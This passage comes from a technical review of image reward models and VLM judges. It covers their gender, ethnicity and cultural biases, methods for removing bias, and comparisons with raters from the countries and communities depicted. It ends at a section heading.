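Plain CLIP had a gender gap of −0.07. Fine-tuning it on HPDv2, which produced HPSv2, moved the gap by 0.68 towards men, the same direction as the human choices. PickScore's average gap was close to CLIP's, but its gaps within some groups were larger, at −0.35 for Latino people and +0.15 for Indian people. HPSv2.1, trained on an unreleased dataset, leaned slightly towards women, the opposite direction from HPSv2. An audit that names only "HPS" is therefore hard to apply to a particular version.

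The two judges in the last rows give the clearest evidence about the cause. Cai and colleagues trained both from a CLIP image encoder on the same 2.94 million pairs of pictures. In one dataset they always labelled the man's picture as better, and in the other, the woman's. The resulting judges had strong and opposite preferences, and tuning generators with them produced strong and opposite changes. Preference data can therefore create a gender bias regardless of the pretraining. The experiment doesn't show that real raters' choices, which are far less one-sided, created a gender bias in HPSv2.0.

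Reversing the labels reversed the direction of the shift but also changed its size. Relative to CLIP, one judge moved 1.60 towards men and the other only 0.67 towards women. Something other than the labels must have contributed, perhaps the pretraining or the 537,660 pairs from HPDv2 that the team added to both datasets.

The evidence on ethnicity is weaker and partly contradicts the paper's claim that reward models amplify a preference for White people. In the scoring test, CLIP gave White people slightly more than an equal share of preference, while HPSv2.0 gave them less. The HPSv2.0 result also conflicts with tests by Abdel Magid and colleagues, in which HPS ranked White people first. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, and possibly different versions of HPS, so its preference for White people may not hold across settings.

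The published ethnicity scores for the videos need recalculating. Cai and colleagues define the score as a group's share of the videos minus one seventh, because they consider seven groups. The lowest possible score would then be −0.14, but the results include −0.43. The groups' shares add up to 100% if the amount subtracted is instead one divided by the number of groups that appear at all, and the last column of the table uses that reading. After tuning with HPSv2.1, the score for White people fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which the paper describes as better balance. But their share of the videos rose from 89% to 93%, and the score fell because only two groups were left. Tuning changed the gender balance a great deal but barely changed the dominance of White people.

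Three small VLMs assigned these gender and ethnicity labels by voting on each video. On 400 videos, the labels correlated with human labels at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the gender results are more reliable.

Reward models for text allow a cleaner test of how pretraining affects bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from two language-model families, Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The base models' value biases persisted in the reward models. An equivalent study for images would train CLIP and BLIP separately on HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, then compare the gaps between demographic groups across the four resulting judges.

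So far, these biases seem to have different sources. The income gap comes from pretraining, since it is present in models that have had no preference training. Preference data can set the direction of a gender bias, as the judges trained on reversed labels show. Fine-tuning probably caused the shift towards White people in HPS, but the cause within it could be the raters, the pictures or the training procedure.

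*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traced the aesthetic predictor's training scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. On about 330,000 works of art, the predictor gave the highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* reports that, in the same audit, filtering at a common cut-off of 6.5 disproportionately kept images whose captions mention women and removed those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. Yet this predictor lowered the share of White people in the noise experiment. A preference for western art evidently doesn't imply a preference for White faces, so an audit of one provides little evidence about the other.

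### Removing the bias from the reward

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes a repair that needs no new preference data. It starts from the finding that the image features behind CLIP-based rewards contain information about perceived race and gender. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on those features, finds the directions that best separate the groups. The method then removes these directions before it computes the reward. For a list of features v and a single direction d of length 1, the new list is

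v′ = v − (v · d) × d

Suppose the features have only two numbers, and the first encodes perceived race. The numbers here are again invented. Two equally good pictures of doctors have the features (0.3, 0.9) and (−0.1, 0.9), and the text has (0.5, 0.8). Multiplying each picture's numbers by the matching numbers for the text and adding the results gives scores of 0.87 and 0.67. Removing the direction (1, 0) changes both pictures' features to (0, 0.9), so both score 0.72. Any difference in the second number would still affect the scores.

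In tests with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, the method restored most of the race and gender entropy that the generators had lost during training on the reward, while preserving image quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the groups:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one group's share. Four equal groups give 2 bits, and a single group gives 0. By this measure, optimising for HPS in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues reduced the racial mix from 1.42 to 0.35 bits.

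The filter is a linear projection, so it removes only what a linear probe can find, and the reward may still respond to race through clothing, hair or setting. The direction it removes may also contain information that the judge needs. For "a photo of a Black woman repairing a car", the judge has to recognise whether the picture shows a Black woman, but the filter removes the features it uses to do this. If such prompts were rare in the test, average faithfulness could stay high even if results on them got worse.

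Restoring lost diversity also leaves the generator's original skew in place. Cai and colleagues' video generator depicted men 90% of the time before tuning, and they avoided a neutral judge because they expected it to preserve or reinforce that skew. Tuning with a judge trained to prefer women lowered the figure to 65%. Because this judge offsets one generator's bias with the opposite bias, it would skew a generator that was already balanced, and its scores are unsuitable for comparing generators.

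Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build a fairness constraint into the reward model's training. In one version, counterfactual fairness, the reward should stay the same when only the demographic attribute changes. They prove that fairness carries over from the reward to the model trained on it, with some loss of accuracy, but their experiments are on text.

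Another option is to train the generator directly for balance. *HoloFair* (2026) does this with a method called Fair-GRPO. It reports that its fairness index rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little change in quality. The newer generator, 3.5 Medium, was less balanced than 1.5 both before and after training.

Training for balance requires defining balance. Cai and colleagues use equal shares for every group as their standard, while Mucher and colleagues compare generated pictures with public population statistics. A generator that drew men in half of its pictures of nurses would be balanced by the first standard but would draw far too many men by the second.

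## Comparison with raters from the culture shown

Matched pictures can show that a judge scores one group higher than another. But checking whether a picture of an Iranian family at prayer or a Polish meal of pierogi is accurate requires someone who knows such scenes. Several teams have therefore recruited raters from the countries shown and compared the judges' scores with theirs.

### Raters from ten countries

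Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed of these comparisons in *CulturalFrames*. They assembled 983 prompts about life in Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. They took statements about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays from the Cultural Atlas, a reference work that draws on interviews with communities, and used GPT-4o to turn them into short prompts. For example, a passage about Indians touching an elder's feet as a sign of respect became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple". Three people from the country shown then checked each prompt, and the team kept it only if at least two recognised the scene and found that it fitted their values.

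Four generators (FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image) each generated one picture per prompt. Imagen 3 refused 290 prompts, mostly because they involved children, and GPT-Image refused five, which left 3,637 pictures. Three raters from the country depicted scored each picture, giving 10,911 ratings. The raters held the country's nationality, had spent most of their childhood there and still lived there, although the team relaxed the last condition for China.

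Raters gave each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt. If they gave less than 1, they marked the words that the image didn't match and explained what was missing. They also rated image quality, flagged stereotypes and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

A fault in a single picture could be an accident, so the team generated four pictures for each of 20 prompts whose pictures raters had criticised. For every prompt, the same fault appeared in at least three of the four pictures.

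### What the prompt leaves unsaid

Nayak and colleagues distinguish explicit expectations, which come from the words of the prompt, from implicit ones, which come from what people who know the occasion would expect to see. In their example, "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding", the bride, groom and vows are explicit, but a faithful picture also needs a sacred fire and a priest.

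TIFA's questions cover only elements of the prompt, so a picture of a couple in red and gold exchanging vows in an otherwise empty hall could earn full marks without the sacred fire. A model that recognized objects more accurately would give the same answers. Only the question "is this a Hindu wedding?" could lower the score for the missing fire, and only if the model has learned that the fire belongs there and treats its absence as serious enough to answer "no". A judge that rates the whole picture, such as VIEScore, can mention the missing fire, but it needs the same knowledge.

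Such omissions are common. Raters gave less than full marks for prompt alignment in 44% of cases. Of these, 50.3% involved only explicit elements, 31.2% only implicit ones, and 17.9% both. So in about 14% of all ratings (0.44 × 0.312), the rater complained only about something the prompt didn't mention.

The share also varies by country. About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil mentioned explicit faults, compared with about a third of those from Japan and Iran. A judge that checked the words of the prompt perfectly would therefore overlook more of the faults in pictures of Japan than in pictures of Canada. This would be a group-dependent error, even though the judge favors neither country.

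Recognizing even the explicit faults often requires cultural knowledge. The words that raters most often marked as wrong included "Iranian", "Brazilian", "Chinese" and "Japanese". Whoever answers a checklist question such as "is the family Brazilian?" has to know what would make a home look Brazilian.

### How closely judges match the raters

Nayak and colleagues compared seven automatic judges with the raters. The table gives Spearman correlations for the two best and the results of two further tests, described below.

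| Judge | Prompt alignment | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without training as a judge | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| UnifiedReward, the same model after such training | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore, using GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| VIEScore, with the human raters' guidelines | 0.32 | – |
| Agreement among the raters | 0.38 | 0.42 |

CLIPScore did consistently badly. HPSv2 was also weak on the overall score, although it was trained on human preferences. One reason may be that people value different things in this setting. The raters' overall scores correlated more strongly with prompt alignment (0.68) than with image quality (0.45), whereas quality often decides side-by-side choices like those in Pick-a-Pic.

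Scores from DeQA, a VLM trained specifically to assess image quality, had a correlation of about zero with the raters' quality scores. This may be partly because the raters had a broader idea of quality. In about half of the low ratings, they said the picture looked unnatural, often because the scene seemed implausible for the culture. But in 70% of the low ratings they also reported distortions and other visible artifacts, which a quality judge should catch. Nayak and colleagues suspect the pictures differ too much from DeQA's training data.

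A correlation of 0.30 is low, yet it isn't far below the 0.38 between one rater and another. Both readings are correct, but the human figure is not an upper limit. Suppose that raters share an opinion of each picture and that each adds some independent random error. If two raters correlate at 0.38, each correlates with the shared opinion at √0.38, or 0.62. A judge that knew the shared opinion exactly would also correlate with a single rater at 0.62, well above the human ceiling. The corresponding figure for VIEScore is

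correlation with the shared opinion = 0.30 / √0.38 = 0.49

VIEScore would thus be somewhat worse than one typical rater (0.62) and much worse than a large panel, whose average approaches 1. This assumes the published 0.30 refers to single ratings. If it refers to the average of three, the result falls to about 0.37.

Some of the disagreement among raters is about how to use the scale more than about the picture. Two Polish raters agreed that the food in one picture wasn't pierogi, but one gave it 0 and the other 0.5. Two German raters had trouble finding the hug in a picture meant to show friends hugging at a café, and both objected to the beer, but their scores also differed by 0.5. Raters may therefore agree more in their written comments than in their scores.

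The raters' comments also show faults in the judge that a correlation hides. For a picture of a Japanese family's New Year meal, VIEScore's explanation cited the prominent osechi-ryori, the traditional holiday dishes, as a strength, but the rater thought the food looked more like sushi. For a picture of pilgrims at Brazil's Aparecida shrine, VIEScore found a close match, but the rater saw a generic Catholic church. Across pictures with faults that at least two raters had described, VIEScore's explanations covered the raters' concerns only partly, averaging 2.19 out of 5, although other language models assigned these scores.

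Newer VLMs such as Gemini 3 Pro are much better judges than GPT-4o, so a current model would probably do better than 0.30 on these pictures.

### Choosing the best of four pictures

In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) used the same ratings to test judges on a practical task. For each of 300 prompts, 30 per country, the judge chose the best of three or four pictures from different generators. Random choices would average an alignment rating of 0.730. The table shows how much each method improved on that.

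| Method | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | −0.073 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.039 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, majority vote over three image orders | 0.065 |
| CLIP | 0.069 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.097 |
| Always the picture with the highest human rating | 0.199 |

The smaller Qwen model chose the first picture 49% of the time, compared with the 28% expected by chance. The larger model showed almost none of this bias and achieved about half of the possible gain. Its true share is probably higher, because each picture has only a few ratings and the top-rated picture's lead is partly due to chance.

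These gains don't necessarily require cultural knowledge, however. Nayak and colleagues report average alignment scores of 0.85 for GPT-Image, 0.79 for Imagen 3, 0.66 for Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for FLUX. Someone who always chose GPT-Image's picture without reading the prompt would gain about 0.12 over a random choice, more than any of the judges gained. The prompts in the two studies aren't identical, but choosing at random gives almost the same average score in both. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the best-rated generator's picture 58% of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. It may have recognised that generator's cleaner style, or the pictures may have matched the prompts better. Comparing several pictures from the same generator would help to separate these explanations.

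A picture that matches the prompt better can also be more stereotyped. When CLIP chose the images, the share of raters who found an explicit element missing fell by 11 percentage points, but the share who saw a stereotype rose by 2.6 points. A smaller version of CLIP improved alignment nearly as much without a detectable rise in stereotypes, so the side effect depends on the model.

### Better instructions or more training

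VIEScore's original instructions to GPT-4o don't include checking for implicit expectations. Nayak and colleagues replaced them with the guidelines they had written for their human raters, including an example from the country concerned. The correlation on prompt alignment rose from 0.30 to 0.32, a statistically significant but small increase, and the average mark for the explanations rose from 2.19 to 2.37. Telling a judge to look for cultural details evidently helps little if it hasn't learned which details to expect.

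Training had a much larger effect. UnifiedReward is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B further trained on human preferences and scores for many kinds of content, with no particular focus on culture. This training raised the correlation on prompt alignment from 0.17 to 0.31 and on image quality from 0.01 to 0.17.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4o was already at 0.30 before it was given the instructions, while the training began with a much weaker judge. Training that wasn't about culture can't have added much knowledge of Japanese holiday food. More likely, it taught the model to convert its existing knowledge into consistent scores. UnifiedReward finished about level with GPT-4o, so general training may mainly help weaker judges catch up.

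In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a judge on the cultural ratings. They paired images generated from the same prompt and dropped the roughly 9% of pairs with close ratings, which left 3,323. They used 70% of these to train a model with about four billion parameters and 15% to test it. The model chose the image with the higher human rating in 83.5% of pairs, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o, 68.0% for PickScore and 52.6% for CLIPScore.

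This is promising, but the lead is hard to interpret. The pictures come from the same four generators, so the new judge could have learned from the ratings to prefer GPT-Image's style, which the other judges had no chance to do. Chang and Chen also don't say whether they kept all pairs from a prompt in the same part of the data. If they didn't, the judge may have seen many of the test pictures during training, paired with different ones. They acknowledge that dropping close pairs makes the task easier than real use.

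The judge receives a fixed instruction to consider family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7%. The team removed the instruction only after training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. Training a judge without the instruction would give a fairer comparison. Testing on new countries and a new generator would show more clearly whether the training taught the judge about culture.

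### Agreement with which people?

All these figures pool the raters from each country, but Nayak and colleagues also found differences within countries. Raters aged 18 to 24 gave an average alignment score of 0.75, and those over 45 gave 0.68, whereas random splits of the raters differed by only 0.01. In Chile, women averaged 0.80 and men 0.68, while in China, men averaged 0.70 and women 0.60. The difference by age was larger in Chile, where the youngest raters averaged 0.77 and the oldest 0.45. However, only 35 people rated the Chilean pictures and their average age was 31, so the older group may have been very small.

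An earlier study by Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, examined differences between regions. They collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The pictures showed six things found in all three regions: bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs and others were made by two image generators. One person from each region answered the same questions about each item, such as whether the object was present, which of two pictures was more appealing, and which regions had similar objects or backgrounds.

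The answers varied by region for every criterion. Annotators in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotypical picture represented a region well. Some relied on their own experience and others looked things up. Because only one person per region rated each picture, a disagreement over a single picture could be personal, but patterns across thousands of pictures are harder to explain that way. Still, each region's pool had only 15 to 25 people, too few to represent a continent.

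CLIPScore was highly reliable at detecting whether an object was present, a question on which people mostly agree, but generally unreliable at assessing whether a picture represented a region. On the regional question, an automatic judge that matches European raters may contradict African raters, and a majority vote over the three regions would hide this disagreement. Hall and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from people both inside and outside the region shown, and telling them whether to follow a fixed definition or their own view.

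People from different countries may disagree about which questions a judge should use. *CultureScore* (2026), which evaluates generated videos with questions about culture, asked raters in nine countries how relevant the questions were. German raters considered 93% of the questions about behaviour relevant, compared with 44% for Japanese raters. The samples were small, but a judge that uses the same questions everywhere may suit some countries much better than others.

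### Two groups of raters, one judge

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on pictures chosen to divide opinion. The researchers generated 626 pictures of food, clothing and architecture from the United States and mainland China. Each came with a question about taste or suitability, answered on a scale from 1 to 5. For instance, food from a convenience store suggests low quality to many Americans but a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people. The task isolates the part of a judgment that depends on who is judging, though it differs from checking a generated picture against its prompt.

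Five American and five Chinese raters, all familiar with both cultures, answered the questions. Raters within each group agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, and both groups recognised which culture a picture showed. But the two groups' answers had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Raters can therefore agree on what a picture contains and still rate it very differently. Because the team looked for contested cases, the results are weak evidence of how often Americans and Chinese people disagree over ordinary pictures.

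*Whose Values Are Generated?* found a similar difference. VLMs agreed poorly with people about which of two images expressed a value more strongly, but the study's automatic evaluator matched human reviewers fairly well on whether an image expressed a value at all, with a kappa of 0.65.

The six judges in *Jury Duty* were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash. The table shows how far, on average, their ratings were from each group's.

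| Pictures | Distance from American raters (points) | Distance from Chinese raters (points) |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

Lee and colleagues show that the judges' scores for Chinese pictures are closer to the Chinese raters' scores than to the American raters' mainly because the judges almost never gave a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that the American raters scored 2 or lower, the judges did the same in only 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. A judge that rarely gives low scores ends up close to whichever group scores higher, and for the Chinese pictures that was the Chinese group. Even a judge that gave every picture a 4 would seem to share Chinese taste.

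The averages support this. American raters scored American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones. The model judges hardly distinguished between the two, scoring American pictures 0.16 points higher. An apparently constant bias in the judges can therefore look like a cultural preference when the two groups of human raters disagree.

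Lee and colleagues argue that a cultural leaning remains even after a correction for this habit, because telling the judges to answer as an American didn't remove it. But even under the strongest version of that instruction, the judges gave low scores in only 22% to 27% of the cases where Americans did. Their rare use of low scores could therefore explain much of the remaining leaning. Adding five rated examples to the prompt made the judges' ratings of Chinese pictures slightly less like the Americans' ratings, whichever group had rated the examples. The country where a model was developed had little effect, about 0.1 points.

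Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 date from spring 2026. There seems to be no comparable test yet of later judges, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or the Gemini 4 models.

### Missing knowledge or bias?

A judge that gives the wrong score to a picture from an unfamiliar culture may be biased against that culture, or it may fail to recognise what the picture shows. Failing to recognise an object can make the score too low or too high. For example, CLIP underrated the clay jugs that serve as a refrigerator in a poor home, and VIEScore overrated the supposed osechi-ryori.

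Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters give correct pictures of Nepali kitchens 9 out of 10 and faulty ones 5. A judge that can't tell them apart gives every picture 7. A second judge detects the faults but is biased against Nepali kitchens and takes a point off each picture, so it gives 8 and 4. Generator A gets a quarter of the kitchens right and generator B three quarters.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
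|---|---|---|
| Raters' average | 6 | 8 |
| Judge without the knowledge | 7 | 7 |
| Judge with the bias | 5 | 7 |

The ignorant judge scores A too high and B too low, so an audit would find favouritism or prejudice depending on which generator it used. This judge also can't tell which generator is better. The biased judge ranks the two correctly but scores Nepali kitchens too low relative to Norwegian ones. Adding a point to every Nepali kitchen's score would correct the biased judge's results but not the ignorant judge's.

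Missing knowledge lowers the judge's correlation with raters within a country, whereas a fixed deduction from a country's scores shows up only in a comparison between countries. A judge can have both faults, and if it lacks knowledge mainly about certain countries, that also makes its error depend on the group.

*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of missing knowledge. Its dataset contains 300 cultural artifacts from 64 countries, including foods, clothes, buildings and festivals. Three people of each country's nationality rated generated pictures of that country's artifacts from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same questions about pictures from three generators, and the table gives its Spearman correlations with the raters.

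| Question | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this likely to be the named artifact? | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| How similar is it to four real photographs? | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| How likely is such an image in your country? | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Gemini's scores matched the raters' more closely on what the object was than on whether the image fitted the country. On the country question, it did no better overall than HPSv2, whose correlations were 0.23, 0.18 and 0.24. But that question is ambiguous. When asked for banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, one generator drew a man who might well be found in Ghana, so a rater could reasonably score the picture high for the country and low for the dumpling.

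Rege and colleagues found that, in its written reasons, Gemini overlooked details specific to a culture and sometimes credited a picture with accurately showing the wrong culture. It praised Chinese features in a picture of Chuseok, a Korean festival, and Egyptian ones in a picture of Takht-e Fulad, a site in Iran. It also invented details, for example about Ghanaian jollof rice. These errors were especially common for countries in the Global South. They look like gaps in knowledge, but it's unclear from a few examples how much of the overall disagreement they explain.

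### Looking things up before scoring

If missing knowledge is the problem, supplying it should reduce the error. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2026), in *CAIRE*, tested this with a judge that rates how relevant a picture is to a given culture. Their system compares the picture with the images in BabelNet, a database of six million entities, and retrieves the 20 closest matches. It then selects the entity whose name best fits the picture and fetches its Wikipedia article. A VLM uses the article and the picture to rate the picture's relevance to each culture from 1 to 5. For a picture of a djembe, for example, the article identifies the object as a West African drum.

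The first test used photographs of 68 rare items, with labels such as countries, religions, Indonesian cities or Bronze Age civilisations. The judge had to pick all the cultures to which an item belonged. Yayavaram and colleagues measured the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of the judge's choices that are correct) and recall (the share of correct cultures that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

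With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the article raised F1 from 41.0 to 65.5. Precision rose from 37.4% to 74.2%, which implies that recall rose from about 45% to 59%. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer wrong attributions, like those Gemini made about Chuseok.

However, the design favours retrieval. GPT-4o proposed the items and their labels, and the team kept only those that matched an existing Wikipedia article. The system could therefore find an article for every item it recognised. Many local customs have no article or only a short one, and these are the customs a judge is least likely to know.

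The second test is closer to judging image generators. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated images of 20 common subjects, such as a breakfast or a ritual, for each of ten countries. People from all ten countries rated how relevant each of the 200 images was to their own country. Giving the judge the article raised its average correlation with these raters only from 0.52 to 0.56. On 200 real photographs of the same subjects, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.66.

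The results for generated pictures differ a great deal by country.

| Raters' country | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| China | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| India | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Nigeria | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Indonesia | 0.60 | 0.53 |

With 200 pictures, a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.05, so the declines for India, Nigeria and Indonesia could be due to chance. The gains for Russia and China are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Retrieval seems to help most where the judge did badly without it.

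Yayavaram and colleagues suggest two reasons for the smaller benefit in this test. Breakfasts and rituals are less obscure than the 68 rare items, so the judge already had more information about them. And a generated picture may show something that doesn't exist, such as a drum that combines parts of several instruments. The system will still give the judge an accurate article about the closest real drum, which isn't the object in the picture.

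## Scoring rules written with the people depicted

When a judge model lacks information about an object, it can look the object up, as CAIRE does, or people who know the object can tell it what to check. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, tested the second approach. They held workshops with 27 people from three communities: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the southern Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They turned the participants' remarks into rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria, and had GPT-4o apply them to 300 generated images.

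### From a concept to a score

The study follows a social science framework that divides measurement into three steps. Researchers first give a vague concept, here "cultural appropriateness", a precise definition. They then turn the definition into an instrument, such as instructions for a judge, and finally apply the instrument to pictures.

Separating the definition from the judging helps to locate errors. When a judge disagrees with people, the definition may leave out something they care about, or the judge may misapply a good definition. A correlation with raters from the country shown, such as VIEScore's 0.30, combines both kinds of error. The framework also lets people without technical training shape the definition, whereas most evaluations involve them only as raters of finished images.

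Each community had two objects. The blind and low-vision participants discussed the guide cane, which a person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille. The objects from Kerala were the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Those from Tamil Nadu were Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds in rows of pits, and the mridangam, a two-headed drum.

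Participants considered 10 pictures of each assistive device or 16 of each Indian object. Blind participants heard a description of each picture and could discuss it with a partner they had brought, who was usually sighted. For every picture, participants said whether a company could show it to the public and why. They then named the features that matter most.

Participants in all three communities wanted the object to look as if it would work and to be distinguishable from similar objects. Blind participants objected to guide canes that looked like walking sticks, which are used mostly by sighted people. A participant from Kerala said of the saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

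The team used these discussions to write 48 criteria, between 5 and 10 per object. A picture counts as appropriate only if it meets all the criteria for its object.

When team members applied the rubrics by hand to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority view for 18 of 20 pictures of assistive devices and 83% of 64 pictures of Indian objects. This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because the rubrics came from discussions of the same pictures. The 88% agreement for the mridangam is especially uninformative because the rubric rejected all 16 pictures, and participants had rejected 14 of them.

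### What a language model would have written

Developers often have a language model write the rubric. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write one rubric per object and compared each with the community's version.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What the workshops established |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Needs a screen for visual feedback | Many have no screen, which a blind user can't read |
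| Guide cane | Needs a red band near the bottom | Red tape often signals a deafblind user, so it isn't required |
| Mridangam | Doesn't mention the black disc on each drumhead | The disc is essential to the drum's tone |
| Pallanguzhi | Needs exactly seven pits per row | The number varies between five and seven |
| Kasavu saree | Cotton or silk | Cotton only |

GPT-4o did well enough on the saree, where the two rubrics largely overlap, and fairly well on Pallanguzhi. It did worst on the notetaker. Its rubric required a screen and described valid braille only as rows of raised dots, but readers need the dots arranged in cells two columns wide and three or four rows high. Such a rubric could penalise an accurate image of a notetaker and accept one with unreadable braille.

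However, the team compared the rubrics only by reading them and didn't score any pictures with GPT-4o's versions. The study therefore shows that the community rubrics describe the objects better, but not how much they would change a judge's verdicts.

### From a remark about tuning to a verdict

Workshop participants from Tamil Nadu explained that the leather straps along the body of the mridangam, a drum, are critical for tuning it. The team turned this into a scoring criterion that requires leather straps running lengthwise and connecting the drum's two heads under high tension.

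GPT-4o then received each picture with its prompt and the full rubric, and scored each criterion 1 or 0. Five generators, including GPT Image-1, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, had generated 50 pictures of each object. The team member who had led the workshops on an object applied its rubric to the same pictures. This annotator marked the straps as proper in 32% of the mridangam pictures, while GPT-4o did so in 88%. GPT-4o scored the criterion 0 in only 14% of the pictures where the straps were missing or wrong. The two agreed on this criterion for 39% of the pictures.

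Yet they agreed on the final verdict for 84% of the drum pictures. One failed criterion is enough to reject a picture, so GPT-4o could overlook the straps and still reject the picture for another fault. The table shows the final verdicts for all six objects. Its last column, calculated from the annotator's verdicts, gives the agreement a judge would reach by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Accepted by annotator (%) | Accepted by GPT-4o (%) | Agreement (%) | Agreement from rejecting everything (%) |
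|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40 | 44 | 84 | 60 |
| Braille notetaker | 8 | 20 | 82 | 92 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Mridangam | 10 | 21 | 84 | 90 |
| Kasavu saree | 12 | 21 | 88 | 88 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 | 17 | 83 | 100 |

A judge that rejected every picture would agree with the annotator at least as often as GPT-4o does on five of the six objects, so agreement of around 80% is weak evidence that GPT-4o judges these pictures well. A developer who filters pictures would want to know how many of the accepted ones are acceptable. According to the published rates, the annotator also accepted about 45% of the pictures that GPT-4o accepted. The share is about 77% for the guide cane, 25% for the notetaker and zero for the boat.

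### Features the judge missed and features nobody can see

Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 39% to 100%. It was above 80% for 44% of the criteria and below 50% for about 10%. Johnson and colleagues contrast the white colour of a guide cane, which had 98% agreement, with the material of a drum's head, which had 46%.

The 98% doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have noticed a cane without any white, because all 50 canes had white sections and it only had to answer "yes". It was generally too lenient, accepting more pictures than the annotator did on 32 of the 48 criteria. It caught only 11% of the deformed canes and none of the Pallanguzhi boards with misshapen or unevenly spaced pits, though there were fewer than ten of each.

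The low figures have two causes. On some criteria, GPT-4o missed shapes or arrangements that a careful person can see in the picture. Agreement was 39% on whether the braille formed valid cells, 43% on the shape of the boat's stern and 53% on the drum's black discs.

Other criteria depend on details that a picture can hardly show. The drumhead has to be goat, cow or buffalo skin, the Pallanguzhi board teak (56%) and the saree cotton (56%). Even a good photograph may not show which material was used, and a generated image has no real drum behind it to check. The annotator had to guess too, so 46% on the drumhead is poor evidence that GPT-4o sees badly.

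The strongest current VLMs are much better at locating and counting things than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so they would probably make fewer mistakes with braille cells and black discs. No one seems to have rerun the six rubrics with them. For materials, the more promising fix is to rewrite the criterion in terms of colour, grain or the way the cloth falls.

Many of the criteria with low agreement were among those the communities considered most important. Braille in invalid cells is unreadable, and a mridangam without its black discs lacks the feature that gives the drum its tone. An average over all criteria would hide this, because easy questions about colour would offset the failures.

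The missed criteria also make the scores less useful to a developer trying to diagnose a particular generator. Scoring by hand with the rubric showed that most of GPT Image-1's unacceptable mridangams had decorative patterns on the body, while the other generators made many more kinds of mistake. GPT-4o detected such patterns in only 18% of the pictures that had them, so its scores would probably not have revealed GPT Image-1's main fault.

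Some of the disagreement comes from the rubrics' wording. A second team member, who hadn't taken part in the workshops, applied the same rubrics and agreed with the first on 88% to 100% of final verdicts for five objects, but on only 64% for the guide cane. GPT-4o's agreement on the cane was higher, at 84%. One annotator had read "sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two sections. The two annotators agreed 58% of the time on the saree rubric's ban on "heavy embellishments", because the first remembered that participants had accepted a patterned border and objected only to decoration on the rest of the cloth. The written rubric left out this distinction, so neither the second annotator nor GPT-4o had it.

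### Accurate pictures and wanted pictures

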